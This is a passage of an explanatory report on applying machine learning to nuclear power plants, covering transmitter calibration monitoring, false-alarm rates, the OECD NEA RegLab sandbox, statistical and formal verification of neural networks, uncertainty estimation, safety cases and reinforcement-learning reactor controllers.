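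The method that the NRC eventually approved is simpler and does not learn the plant's behavior from data. In July 2020, Analysis and Measurement Services Corporation (AMS), a US company, asked the NRC to approve a way of extending calibration intervals for pressure, level and flow transmitters. The *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* describes software that averages the readings of a group of transmitters measuring the same thing and flags any transmitter that strays too far from that average. A separate analysis of the noise in each signal checks for faults that make a transmitter respond slowly without shifting its reading.

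An average can't reveal a drift common to the whole group, and the NRC's staff asked about this problem. AMS found no common drift in hundreds of transmitter records or in many fuel cycles at Sizewell B in England. The staff still wanted a "backstop", a maximum time that a group can run before technicians calibrate at least one of its instruments by hand.

Sizewell B also supplied the best evidence on accuracy, because for some years the plant ran both kinds of check at once. In 81.8% of calibrations, the monitoring gave the same result as the technicians' checks. In 17.7%, the monitoring flagged a transmitter that turned out to need no adjustment. In the remaining 0.5%, technicians found a bad calibration that the monitoring had missed. AMS argued that ordinary human error in manual calibration would have caused more trouble than that, and the staff accepted that the method was effective.

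The 0.5% is a share of all calibrations, and most transmitters are healthy, so the monitoring would have missed a much larger share of those that needed adjustment. AMS says that about 10% need adjustment in a typical cycle. If that held at Sizewell B, 1,000 calibrations would include about 100 transmitters that needed adjustment, and the monitoring would have missed 5 of them, or 5%. If only 5% needed adjustment, as in the studies that the 2006 survey cites, the miss rate would be 10%. Either rate may well be tolerable when four channels vote and the backstop catches what remains.

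According to AMS, the NRC gave its approval in August 2021. The company says six reactor units have since received permission to use the method and owners have applied for 11 more. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2022) shows the owner of Vogtle 1 and 2 in Georgia proposing such a change on the basis of the AMS report. In Europe, EDF uses a form of averaging, with regulatory approval, to monitor transmitters across its French fleet. Sizewell B also uses averaging, and Nuclear Engineering International's *The Sizewell B experience* explains that the plant benefits more from it than most because it has two to three times as many instruments as an average US plant.

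So the documented approvals of longer intervals are based on averages. The 2006 survey had suggested that regulators might favour methods that are easier to understand. Learned models are still attractive for instruments with few duplicates, such as those for a turbine pressure that only two channels measure, and for drift that affects a whole group of instruments.

### From a bad sensor to a faulty plant

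The same residuals can also reveal faults in plant equipment. If a pump's vibration, temperature and flow no longer vary together as expected, and the sensors are sound, something may be wrong with the pump. At Palo Verde, the kernel-based system detected a failed temperature sensor in the reactor coolant circuit and a failed seal on a reactor coolant pump. These two real faults are stronger evidence than many simulated ones, but the NRC survey doesn't give the number of faults the system missed or how often it raised false alarms.

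The IAEA counts anomaly detection and fault diagnosis among the classic uses of machine learning in reactor operation. Developers can train an anomaly detector using only records of normal operation, and it flags current data that differ from them. A fault classifier also identifies the cause, but training one requires many correctly labeled examples of each fault.

Operating plants can't supply enough examples of serious faults to train a machine learning model. They record normal data every second, but a particular kind of serious fault may have occurred only once in the industry's history, at a plant whose pumps, valves and instruments differ from those of the plant being monitored. Operators can't deliberately damage a reactor to collect more examples, so developers use simulators, which can produce thousands of leaks of many sizes and record exactly when each one began.

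Simulator data differ from plant data in ways that can affect what a model learns. Simulated sensors may have no noise, or more regular noise than real ones. In a real plant, transmitters drift, valves leak slightly, and technicians take equipment out of service for repair. Crews also respond to faults, and their actions change the readings the software uses to identify those faults. A classifier trained on simulator data may rely on a small, clean relationship between two signals that holds in the simulator's equations but is obscured by noise in a real plant.

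For this reason, an accuracy figure means little without knowing how the developers tested the classifier. If they cut simulated runs into one-second samples and shuffled them, the test set will contain samples taken one second away from samples in the training set, and the classifier needs only to recognize the run. Each run has to go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Average accuracy can also hide complete failure on one type of fault. A classifier trained on 20 fault types and tested equally on each will score 95% if it gets 19 of them right every time and never recognizes the twentieth.

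Faults outside the list are harder still. A typical classifier computes a raw score z for each fault it knows and converts the scores to percentages with the formula exp(z) / Σexp(z). Suppose it knows only a pipe leak, a pump failure and a bad sensor, and a relief valve sticks open instead, as at Three Mile Island. The raw scores might be 3, 1 and 0, which the formula turns into 84%, 11% and 4%, so the screen shows a pipe leak at 84%. The percentages always add up to 100, so they only compare the known faults with each other and don't show whether any of them fits.

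A developer can test for this by removing one fault type from the training data, presenting it afterwards, and counting how often the software reports that it has no match. Training on one simulator and testing on another gives some idea of how much the results depend on one simulator's equations. The developer can then use recordings from the real plant to measure how often the software raises false alarms in normal operation, which is the one thing that plant data can measure well. The NRC's contractor has asked for similar testing. Dennis's recommendations include guidance on data quality and on systematic testing that covers rare events.

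### A very small error rate can produce very many alarms

Suppose that an anomaly detector checks the plant once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in only 0.1% of checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the detector produces about 526 false alarms. If the plant has two real faults that year and the detector catches both, only 2 of about 528 alarms are genuine, and more than 99% are false.

For half of one detector's alarms to be genuine, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4 in a million checks. A hundred detectors with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, each watching a different piece of equipment, would together raise about 144 false alarms a day.

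Engineers can reduce the number of false alarms by waiting for more evidence. In a sequential test, the computer adds up evidence from successive readings and decides only when the total has moved far enough in either direction. To look for a drift as big as the normal noise, it measures each residual r in units of that noise and adds r − ½ to a running total. On average, the total falls by half a point per reading if the sensor is healthy and rises by the same amount if it has drifted. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per decision and a 1% chance of a miss, the alarm sounds when the total reaches about +6.9. At about −4.6, the computer clears the sensor and restarts the test. Clearing a healthy sensor takes around nine minutes, so the computer makes about 57,000 decisions a year and raises about 57 false alarms instead of 526. However, the test takes about 14 minutes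 to catch the drift, a delay that hardly matters for a transmitter but could matter a great deal for a leak.

This calculation assumes that errors in successive minutes are unrelated, which often isn't true. If a hot afternoon pushes the plant slightly outside the conditions in the library, the residuals may be wrong for hours, and adding them up only increases the calculated confidence in a wrong result. But errors that come in long runs also cause fewer separate interruptions. If the 526 false results arrived in hour-long blocks, staff would deal with about nine episodes a year.

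How many false alarms are acceptable depends on who receives them. An engineer in a monitoring centre might tolerate one or two a day. A control-room crew that has learned to expect false alarms may respond slowly to a real one.

### The RegLab exercise

In 2025 several regulators worked through what approving a detector of this kind would require, in the International RegLab Project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). RegLab is a regulatory "sandbox" in which developers, plant operators and regulators examine a proposal together before anyone applies for a licence. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) describes a British pilot that helped to establish the idea, and an international pilot followed in 2024.

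According to *International RegLab Project* (Smeatham and Sefta, 2025), the first full cycle ran from August to October 2025. It focused on AI that monitors plant data in real time and flags inconsistencies, such as an instrument starting to drift or equipment starting to fail. Participants turned a problem statement into a use case, then wrote a mock safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The mock case also covered security, environmental protection and safeguards (the controls that keep nuclear material out of weapons). Participants examined all this in depth over two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

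The nuclear regulators of Canada, France, Japan, Spain, Britain and the United States supported the project, as did the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. EPRI and an IAEA network on innovation in operating plants cooperated. The group is unusually broad, and its members' views are good evidence of what a real applicant would hear. The case was hypothetical, so these views don't show that such a detector works.

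According to the OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the project's participants saw earlier warnings, larger safety margins and lower costs as possible benefits of AI. They wanted AI systems to "show their working" through quantitative justifications that an auditor can check. But they concluded that an explanation is not enough where the safety stakes are high, and that the plant must still have other layers of protection in case the AI is wrong.

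A kernel model's estimate can be fully explainable and still be wrong. In the three-sensor example, the estimate is 88% one stored state and 12% another. An auditor could repeat that sum and find no error in the arithmetic, even though the estimate understates the drift and casts doubt on two good sensors.

The participants' other main concern was data assurance. They asked for high-quality, properly controlled data that represents the conditions in which the system will work, and stressed that having a lot of data isn't enough. For an anomaly detector, somebody has to show that the "normal" records really were normal. For a fault classifier, somebody presumably also has to show that simulated faults resemble real ones, which is much harder when there are hardly any real faults to compare them with.

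The report recommends that working groups develop good practice for assuring nuclear AI. Their first topics would include standards for verification and validation, practical limits on where plants may use AI, ways to manage the remaining risk, training for developers and users, and common data labels so that plants can combine their records. Further cycles in 2026 and 2027 are due to cover AI in operational support, in preparing safety cases and in cyber security.

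## How could anyone show that a learned component is reliable enough?

RegLab's participants listed standards for verification and validation among the first gaps to fill. Nuclear plants already have such standards for ordinary software, and CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest them as a starting point for AI. IEC 60880, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers software for Category A functions, the ones most important to safety. IEEE 7-4.3.2, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets criteria for computers in safety systems. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, notes that AI will run on a digital platform and will therefore have to meet the requirements for instrumentation and control, even those that don't mention AI.

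### Justifying ordinary safety software

Suppose a computer takes over the pressurizer's high-pressure trip. Engineers first write the requirement, which is to trip the reactor when at least two of the four channels read 2385 psig or more. A programmer turns this into a few lines of code that count the high channels. Reviewers must be able to trace every requirement to particular lines and every line back to a requirement, so that they can find missing functions and code that nobody asked for.

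People who didn't write the program then read it and test it. They run all 16 combinations of high and normal channels, try readings just below, at and just above the limit, and record that every branch has run. The program repeats in a fixed cycle, so engineers can add up the time its longest path takes and show that it will always send a trip signal in time. These checks give an assessor reasons to believe that few faults remain, but they don't produce a failure probability, even for ordinary software.

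Now suppose a neural network with 5,000 adjustable numbers estimates the pressure from a dozen other readings. Some of these steps still work as before, but others no longer apply because reviewers have nothing to examine.

| Step | Trip program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | A complete rule for every input | Often only a limit on the error |
| Traceability | Each line leads to a requirement | No single number leads to a requirement, though engineers can trace the training data |
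| Review | Reviewers can follow the logic | Reviewers can follow the program that runs the network, but not the meaning of its 5,000 numbers |
| Branch testing | Exercises every decision | One input may exercise nearly every line |
| Predictable timing | Fixed cycle | Also fixed, but a language model takes longer over a longer answer |
| Version control | Frozen program | Frozen program and frozen numbers |

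The lack of a complete requirement is the most serious problem, because all the later steps depend on that requirement. Engineers can require a pressure estimate to stay within 15 psi of the true value. They can't write an equally complete rule for recognizing every fault that needs a trip, and if they could, they would probably program the rule instead of training a network. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), which deals with aircraft collision avoidance, adds that even a complete specification would not be enough, because training doesn't guarantee a network that meets it. It concludes that the aviation software standard, DO-178C, is not applicable to neural networks.

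Branch testing fails for a simple neural network because the program that runs it is a short loop of multiplications and additions. Testers could reach almost full coverage with their first input and still know very little about how the network would respond to any other input.

Training software resembles a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into machine instructions, and both nuclear standards include requirements for software tools. To classify such a tool, CNSC, ONR and NRC would consider whether it can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. Engineers can compare a compiler's instructions with the original text, but a training program starts from data, so they mostly have to judge the component it produces by how it behaves.

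### Testing by the thousand

Statistical testing requires no knowledge of what happens inside a component. Testers present n demands, drawn at random from those that the plant could produce, and count the failures. If the component fails each demand with probability p, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure probability of p or worse, testers choose a small risk a of being fooled by luck, and they need (1 − p)ⁿ to be no larger than a. That gives:

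n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure probability to rule out | Demands without failure, 95% confidence | Demands without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

To show with 95% confidence that a component's probability of failure per demand is below p, testers need roughly 3/p demands without a failure. Matching the estimate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ for a Westinghouse protection system would therefore take about 136,000 demands in a row without a failure. Testers can allow for one failure if they decide to beforehand, but they then need about 47,000 demands instead of 30,000 to rule out a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. If the developers retrain the component to fix the failure, testing must start again because the retrained component is a new one.

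Bye contrasts the 94% accuracy that AI engineers may quote with the failure rates near 10⁻⁶ that nuclear process control requires. If both figures are per demand, the AI's failure rate is about 60,000 times too high. The 94% may also not describe reliability in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that accuracy is a score on a particular dataset, which may not represent the inputs a system receives in service. Reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated time in a stated environment.

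The assumptions behind the formula are usually harder to satisfy than the need for computing time. If a simulator needs ten minutes per demand, 30,000 demands take about seven months on one machine, or two days on a hundred.

**A reliability test needs independent, realistic demands.** Thirty thousand readings taken one second apart from ten simulated accidents are closer to ten demands than to 30,000. The mix of accidents also affects the measured reliability. Suppose a component never misses a large leak but misses one small leak in 100. If 1% of the leaks in the test are small, its failure probability in the test is 1 in 10,000. If 20% of the leaks at the plant are small, its failure probability there is 1 in 500.

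Engineers call the frequency of each kind of demand the operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get about 87% right answers, and someone who asked them in the reverse ratio would get about 59%. Rare accidents have no long record of real frequencies, so testers would have to defend their mix of test demands with risk studies and engineering judgement.

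A plant that tested one version of a trained model and installed another would have the wrong reliability figure, because even repeating the same training can change the result. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, trained a network to imitate MAAP, a computer code that simulates severe accidents. The network forecasts ten quantities, such as pressures and water levels, over the three days after a Korean-designed reactor loses the water that cools its pumps and other equipment. They trained four versions with the same data and method but different random seeds, which set such things as a network's starting values. On the same 1,100 test accidents, the versions produced 30, 35, 51 and 53 forecasts that were less accurate than a flat line at each quantity's average.

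A reliability claim also depends on judging correctly whether each test succeeded. If the judge misses half the failures, a clean run of 30,000 demands supports a claim of only 1 in 5,000. The definition of failure can matter even more. Jeong and colleagues used a screening rule to pick out forecasts that looked trustworthy. For one version of the network, the rule accepted 202 of 550 forecasts. None was worse than the flat line, so the formula above gives an upper limit of 1.47% on the failure probability. They then judged the accepted forecasts by the temperature of the steam and water leaving the core. A forecast failed this check if its peak was wrong by more than 100 kelvin, if it crossed a threshold of 1477 kelvin more than an hour early or late, or if only one of the forecast and the simulation crossed the threshold. On average over the four versions, 8.8% of accepted forecasts failed.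 The 1.47% limit applies only to the flat-line definition, and an operator would probably care more about the temperature.

### Proving what a network can output

Formal verification covers all the inputs in a range at once, including those that nobody thought to test. A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in a common type, replaces a negative result with zero. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, 2x − y), with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The sum is smallest when x = 0.4 and y = 0.3, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and largest when x = 0.6 and y = 0.1, which gives 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Because the sum is never negative, the output also stays between 0.5 and 1.1 for every input in these ranges.

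A verifier passes such ranges from layer to layer, but they soon become too wide. Suppose a second neuron computes max(0, x + y), which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the network subtracts this value from the first neuron's. Combining the two ranges gives an upper bound of 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 on the output. The real maximum is 0.4, because the first neuron reaches its maximum when x is large and the second reaches its minimum when x is small, and x can't be both at once. The network therefore meets a requirement that its output never exceed 0.5, but this calculation can't prove it.

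The remedy is to split the range of x in two. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, the same method gives a maximum of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. For x between 0.5 and 0.6, it gives 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5. Both halves meet the requirement, so the proof is complete. The leading verification tools work in much the same way, with tighter formulas for the ranges. But the number of cases grows quickly with more splits. If 50 neurons could each be either at zero or above it, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and a good tool has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

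In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the required property in 1,982 and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters (the adjustable numbers) to 138 million, but the number of problems solved doesn't show that the tools can verify anything of that size. Many problems cover a very small range of inputs. For example, a tool may have to determine whether a network will keep its label for a picture if every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of the brightness scale. In one trial with 60,000 questions of this general kind about six image networks, the winning tool ran out of time on 5%, with a limit of nearly 17 minutes per question.

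For a set of problems about transformers, the type of network behind language models, the proposers cut their networks to about 70,000 parameters because larger ones are so hard to verify. Language models can have billions. Size is probably not the main obstacle for small plant components, though. A network that estimates one pressure from a dozen readings is roughly the scale of the competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and 13,000 parameters each.

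Verification tools have bugs too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner returned one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, returned none, and its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A nuclear assessor would want evidence about the tool before accepting its proofs, and would ask about rounding, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use.

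### From the network to the plant

Suppose somebody proves that a network always commands the pressurizer's spray valves to open fully above 2310 psig. The proof doesn't show that the transmitter is accurate, that the valves move, or that the spray lowers the pressure fast enough. It also can't show that opening the valves is the right response to every fault.

To draw any conclusions about the plant, engineers have to add a model of how it responds. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and Strong (2021) used a model of an aircraft's motion to determine which outputs from collision-avoidance networks would be safe. They then combined the model with verified limits on the networks' outputs to calculate a probabilistic guarantee. This guarantee depends on the motion model as much as on the network.

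Some of the competition's problems also include the controlled system, but on a small scale. One set has systems with two to six variables. Another replaces a drone with a small network that imitates its motion, so a proof of stability strictly applies only to the network. An equivalent proof for a reactor would need a much larger model, which someone would have to justify separately.

Feedback adds to the difficulty because a controller's output changes the plant, which changes the controller's next input, so small errors can build up. Errors built up in the same way in a forecast by Jeong and colleagues' network, which used each prediction as an input to the next. Its typical error grew from 0.16% of a quantity's range at the first step to 8.3% by the end of the three days. Evidence about a single step, whether from a test or a proof, can therefore make repeated use look much more reliable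 than it is.

The closest nuclear example of formal verification seems to come from fusion research. *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation* (2025) tried the verifier Marabou on neural networks that approximate the balance of forces in a magnetically confined plasma. This is a useful exercise for the tool, but far from verifying a fission plant's controls.

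### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Tests and proofs apply only to the conditions they cover, so the plant needs some way to detect when it has left them. Checking each reading against its usual range can miss an unusual combination of readings. Suppose two temperatures normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the state is ordinary. If one is two standard deviations above and the other two below, something unusual has happened, even though each reading is as far from its average as before.

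The Mahalanobis distance D takes the correlation into account. For two readings, it is:

D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

D is about 2.1 when both temperatures are high and about 8.9 when one is high and the other is low. An engineer can set a cut-off between these values and have the software withhold its answer when D exceeds it.

Jeong and colleagues based their screening rule on this distance. They calculated it for all ten quantities at every step of a forecast, averaged it over the three days, and set the cut-off so that 40% of a separate group of 550 accidents would pass. The rule accepted the 202 already mentioned from another 550 accidents and sent the other 348 to the full MAAP code. Eighteen of these 550 forecasts were worse than the flat line, and the rule rejected all 18. A simpler score, which counted how often individual readings left their usual ranges, had almost no useful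 relationship with the error.

The rule worked much less well for the temperature errors. Between a forecast that was worse than the flat line and one that wasn't, the worse one had the larger distance about 90% of the time. Between a forecast that failed the temperature check and one that passed, the failed one had the larger distance only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Measuring distance from normal can't reveal a wrong forecast that looks normal.

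There are other reasons to treat the rule as only a promising experiment, and the researchers themselves say that the distance is not a safety gate. The rule rejects 63% of cases, which is tolerable in an office study where MAAP can take over but might make a control-room aid useless. The researchers chose the 40% level after comparing several rules on the same accidents, so they describe the 1.47% limit as nominal and leave confirmation on new simulations for later. All the accidents also came from one reactor design, one simulation code and one family of events. A completely different kind of accident would be a harder test of whether the distance can detect unfamiliar cases.

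### Measuring uncertainty

A component can also estimate how far off its answer might be. These estimates are calibrated if they match observed results, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) covers methods for making these estimates, including deep ensembles and conformal prediction.

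Developers build a deep ensemble by training several networks, and they treat the spread of the networks' answers as a measure of uncertainty. But the ensemble can suffer a form of common-cause failure, because networks trained on the same records can easily agree on a wrong answer, especially where the records are sparse.

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set the margin of error for its later estimates. Suppose engineers compare a finished pressure model with 99 new measurements and sort the errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 6 psi, they report each later estimate as "plus or minus 6 psi". As long as later cases come from the same mix of conditions as those 99, the true pressure will lie inside the interval at least 95% of the time on average. The method works for any model, but a poor one gets wide intervals.

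Because the 95% target applies on average, a plant that spends 99% of its time in steady operation could meet it even if the intervals were wrong in every transient. An assessor would therefore ask for separate figures for start-ups, trips and leaks, the conditions for which real data are scarcest. The assessor might also ask how certain the 95% is. The NRC's 95%/95% condition for instrument monitoring requires both 95% coverage and 95% confidence in that coverage. By the formula for statistical testing, supporting such a claim would take 59 independent cases without a miss for each kind of condition.

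### What an explanation is worth to an assessor

An explanation method estimates which inputs led to an output. It could help an assessor find a component that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons, such as a fault classifier that relies on a quirk of the simulator. For example, if a "pump failure" diagnosis appears to rest mainly on a signal with no physical connection to the pump, the developers can investigate why.

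The IAEA warns that the most accurate models are generally the hardest to explain. Bye doubts that anyone will be able to explain formally how such systems work internally, but he thinks a system may be able to give the reasons for its conclusions, which people can check against the plant.

Jeong and colleagues tested a popular kind of explanation, the "attention" weights that their network assigns to moments in its recent past. They checked whether these weights followed important events in the accident. In 38 of 42 sampled accidents, moments of rapid change tended to get more weight, but the relationship was weak, with a typical rank correlation of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the accident where the network made its largest error, the weights did not reflect the equipment action that had pushed the plant outside its usual range. The researchers analyzed an earlier version of the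 network than the one they screened, and they present the weights as a description, not as proof of how the network works.

An assessor can test an explanation of a learned component's output by replacing the supposedly decisive signal with a neutral value. The output should change. If it doesn't, either the explanation is wrong or other signals carry the same information. Either result is useful, but it applies only to that case and doesn't produce a failure rate. Explanations are probably most useful for finding faults that developers can fix, and weak as evidence that no faults remain.

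### Can anyone quantify the failure probability?

In 2024 CNSC, ONR and NRC wrote that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They said this made it difficult to trust such a component with a function at any level of integrity. If that were true without qualification, no amount of testing could produce a failure probability for the component that a plant's risk analysis could use.

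Taken literally, the regulators' claim was too strong when they wrote it, because the statistical formula applies to any fixed component that people can test and judge, learned or not. The regulators also argue that testing alone can't give significant assurance, because complex systems have too many internal states. That is a good objection to exhaustive testing, but a statistical test samples demands and doesn't need to visit every internal state. The weakness of a statistical test is that its result depends on how the demands are chosen.

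The more recent *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) addresses that weakness directly. It gives a method for estimating the probability of failure on demand, a measure nuclear engineers already use, for several language-model programs working together. An assessor divides the demands into types of similar difficulty and tests each program on each type. The assessor then combines the results according to how the workflow uses the programs, for example by majority vote. Weighting each type by how often it occurs gives the overall probability of failure, Σpₖqₖ, where pₖ is the frequency of type k and qₖ is the workflow's failure probability on that type.

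The frequencies are uncertain when records are short, so the method uses a range for each one. Suppose a plant has logged 98 demands, all routine. In a standard form of this calculation, the assessor adds a small allowance, here 2 extra demands, that could belong to any type. The share of unusual demands then lies between 0 and 2 in 100. If the system fails on 1 routine demand in 1,000 and 1 unusual demand in 10, its overall failure probability lies between 0.10% and 0.30%. About two-thirds of the upper figure comes from unusual demands, which the plant has not yet recorded.

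Methods that show some of the uncertainty do exist in 2026, but none of this work measures a learned component against the demands of an operating nuclear plant. In the case study for *More Agents, More Reliable?*, each demand is a substance for the programs to consider. Jeong and colleagues' limit of 1.47% applies to an office tool tested on simulations. It is also far too high for a protection system, since even a limit 150 times lower would be only about 1 in 10,000.

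A narrower version of the regulators' statement is easier to defend. For a small, frozen component with a clear definition of failure, testers can support a failure probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 per demand, provided they can justify their choice of test demands. For rare accidents and probabilities of 1 in 10,000 or lower, nobody has shown that simulated demands are realistic enough for the result to mean much, although the calculation is just as easy.

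### Building a safety case from partial evidence

No single kind of evidence is enough, so a safety case has to combine several. The IAEA recommends starting by asking what could go wrong, what would follow, and whether other layers of defence remain if the AI fails. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest a gap analysis, in which the plant lists the existing standards that apply, finds the parts that don't fit AI, and decides how to handle the remaining risk.

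Suppose a plant wants to use a neural network to decide which pressure transmitters its technicians should calibrate. The main claim in the plant's case for doing this might be that it doesn't make a failed reactor trip noticeably more likely. The case could support that claim as follows.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The computer runs the approved network, on time | Code review, timing analysis, version control | Whether the approved network is any good |
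| Within its training range, the estimate stays inside a stated band | Formal proof | Whether the band is narrow enough to be useful |
| The network misses fewer than 1 in 100 real drifts | About 300 independent tests without a miss | Whether the test drifts resemble real ones |
| The software withholds its estimate in unfamiliar conditions | Tests with conditions left out of the training data | Wrong estimates that look normal |
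| One missed drift can't prevent a trip | Four separate channels and periodic calibration by hand | A drift shared by all the channels |

The rows strengthen one another only if they could be wrong for different reasons. If the training data, the 300 test drifts and the unfamiliar conditions all come from the same simulator, one error in the simulator could undermine all three rows. An assessor who treated those rows as independent evidence would make the same mistake as an engineer who counts two badly maintained breakers as two protections.

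The last row matters most. Bye makes the general point that a plant may be able to use AI safely if the safety claim is based on traditional systems in parallel with it. Suppose that a network fails once in 100 demands, a conventional backup fails once in 10,000, and 5% of the backup's failures have a cause that also disables the network. The two would then fail together about 6 times in a million demands, compared with once if their failures were unrelated. Making the network ten times more reliable would only reduce this to about 5 in a million, and demonstrating that improvement would take about 2,700 more failure-free tests. The assessor would do better to look for shared causes of failure, such as a common sensor or power supply.

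A plant can also collect evidence after installation. The IAEA suggests that a system could begin by giving recommendations while people run the plant in the traditional way, and take on more only if it meets targets the plant has written down. This tests the system on real demands without relying on it, but evidence about accidents accumulates very slowly. If 100 plants each had one real need for an automatic trip every year, they would take 30 years to collect the 3,000 demands that could rule out a failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

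Instrument drift is much more common. If 60 plants each had 100 transmitters and 5% of them needed adjustment, there would be about 300 real drifts in one fuel cycle, and the technicians' calibrations would show which transmitters had drifted. That is enough to test the "1 in 100" claim on real equipment, but only if all the plants used the same network. If each plant trained its own network, a good result at one would be weak evidence about the others, and each would need decades to reach 300 drifts.

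## Could AI control a reactor if its errors were contained?

Engineers design nuclear plants to withstand errors by ordinary control systems. For example, if a failed transmitter makes the pressurizer's controller open the sprays and pressure falls too far, a separate low-pressure trip still shuts the reactor down. Some engineers argue that the same arrangement would let a plant use a learned controller that nobody can prove safe. Researchers have tested such controllers mainly in simulators, but in July 2026 some reported using one on a working research reactor.

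### Learning by trial and error

Suppose a plant's controller moves control rods, which absorb neutrons, to cut power from 100% to 80% when demand for electricity falls and to raise it again later. The power keeps changing for a while after the rods stop, partly because some neutrons appear up to a minute or so after the fission that leads to them. A good controller therefore has to anticipate this later change when it moves the rods.

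In reinforcement learning, a computer trains the controller by trial and error. Every second, the controller receives the state of the plant, such as the present power, the target and the rod positions. It responds with an action, such as inserting the rods by two steps. A simulator calculates the next state, and a formula gives the action a score, called the reward. A simple reward for following a power target is:

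r = −|P − P*| − 0.1m − c

Here P is the power in percent, P* is the target, m is the number of steps the rods moved, and c is a penalty that applies only when the power passes a limit. The controller is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its numbers to maximize the expected total:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. At first the network's actions are almost random. The computer runs thousands of simulated manoeuvres and, after each batch, changes the network so that actions followed by unusually high total rewards become more likely.

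Small choices in these formulas can have large effects. Suppose that letting the power briefly overshoot the limit on the way up would reduce tracking error by 10 points. Training would favour the overshoot with c = 5 but not with c = 50. The choice of γ matters too. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a second, a reward 100 seconds ahead counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward three hours ahead counts for practically nothing. After a reduction in reactor power, xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up over several hours, so training with this γ would give that effect almost no weight.

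Constrained learning reduces the guesswork in setting the penalty. Developers set an allowance d for the expected number of limit violations, C, and maximize G − λ(C − d). During training, the computer raises λ whenever C exceeds d. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) applies this method to a model of an advanced reactor. Because C is an average over simulated runs, a controller can stay within its allowance and still break a limit badly in a rare case.

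Other researchers have studied microreactors, which are very small and may have few staff on site. Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers to follow power demand by turning drums that absorb neutrons on one side. The University of New Mexico's Institute for Space and Nuclear Power Studies (UNM-ISNPS, 2026) trained neural networks to control a computer model of a sodium-cooled microreactor that would produce 1 to 10 megawatts of heat.

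Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) report in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* that controllers trained by reinforcement learning have often followed power changes better than standard controllers, though in simplified simulations. They add that reinforcement learning needs a lot of training, is sensitive to the choice of reward and is hard to transfer to another reactor design. The training also has to take place in a simulator, because trial and error on a power reactor would mean trying actions with unknown results.

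### Learning from recorded runs

Lee and colleagues avoid trial and error by training on recorded examples. They started with a small language model of 360 million parameters and trained it on up to 100,000 runs of KOMODO, a simulator of pressurized water reactors. Each run is a line of eight numbers: the starting power, the target power, and a position, a time and a speed for each of two banks (groups) of control rods.

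The model first learned what valid rod commands look like, without seeing any power figures. It then learned which commands go with which power changes. Neither stage used a reward signal. Without the first stage, the model succeeded in only 0.3% of tests.

For the main test, the researchers gave the trained model 2,000 new power changes and ran each of its commands in KOMODO. They counted a run as a success if the final power was within 5% of the target. They compared the model with a simple rule that multiplies the desired power change by a fixed number, called a gain, to get the rod movement. A better version of the rule has six gains for power changes of different sizes and directions.

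| Controller | Runs within 5% of the target |
|---|---|
| Language model, 1,000 training runs | 36.9% |
| Language model, 10,000 training runs | 83.9% |
| Language model, 100,000 training runs | 97.4% |
| Rule with one gain | 40.7% |
| Rule with six gains | 75.8% |

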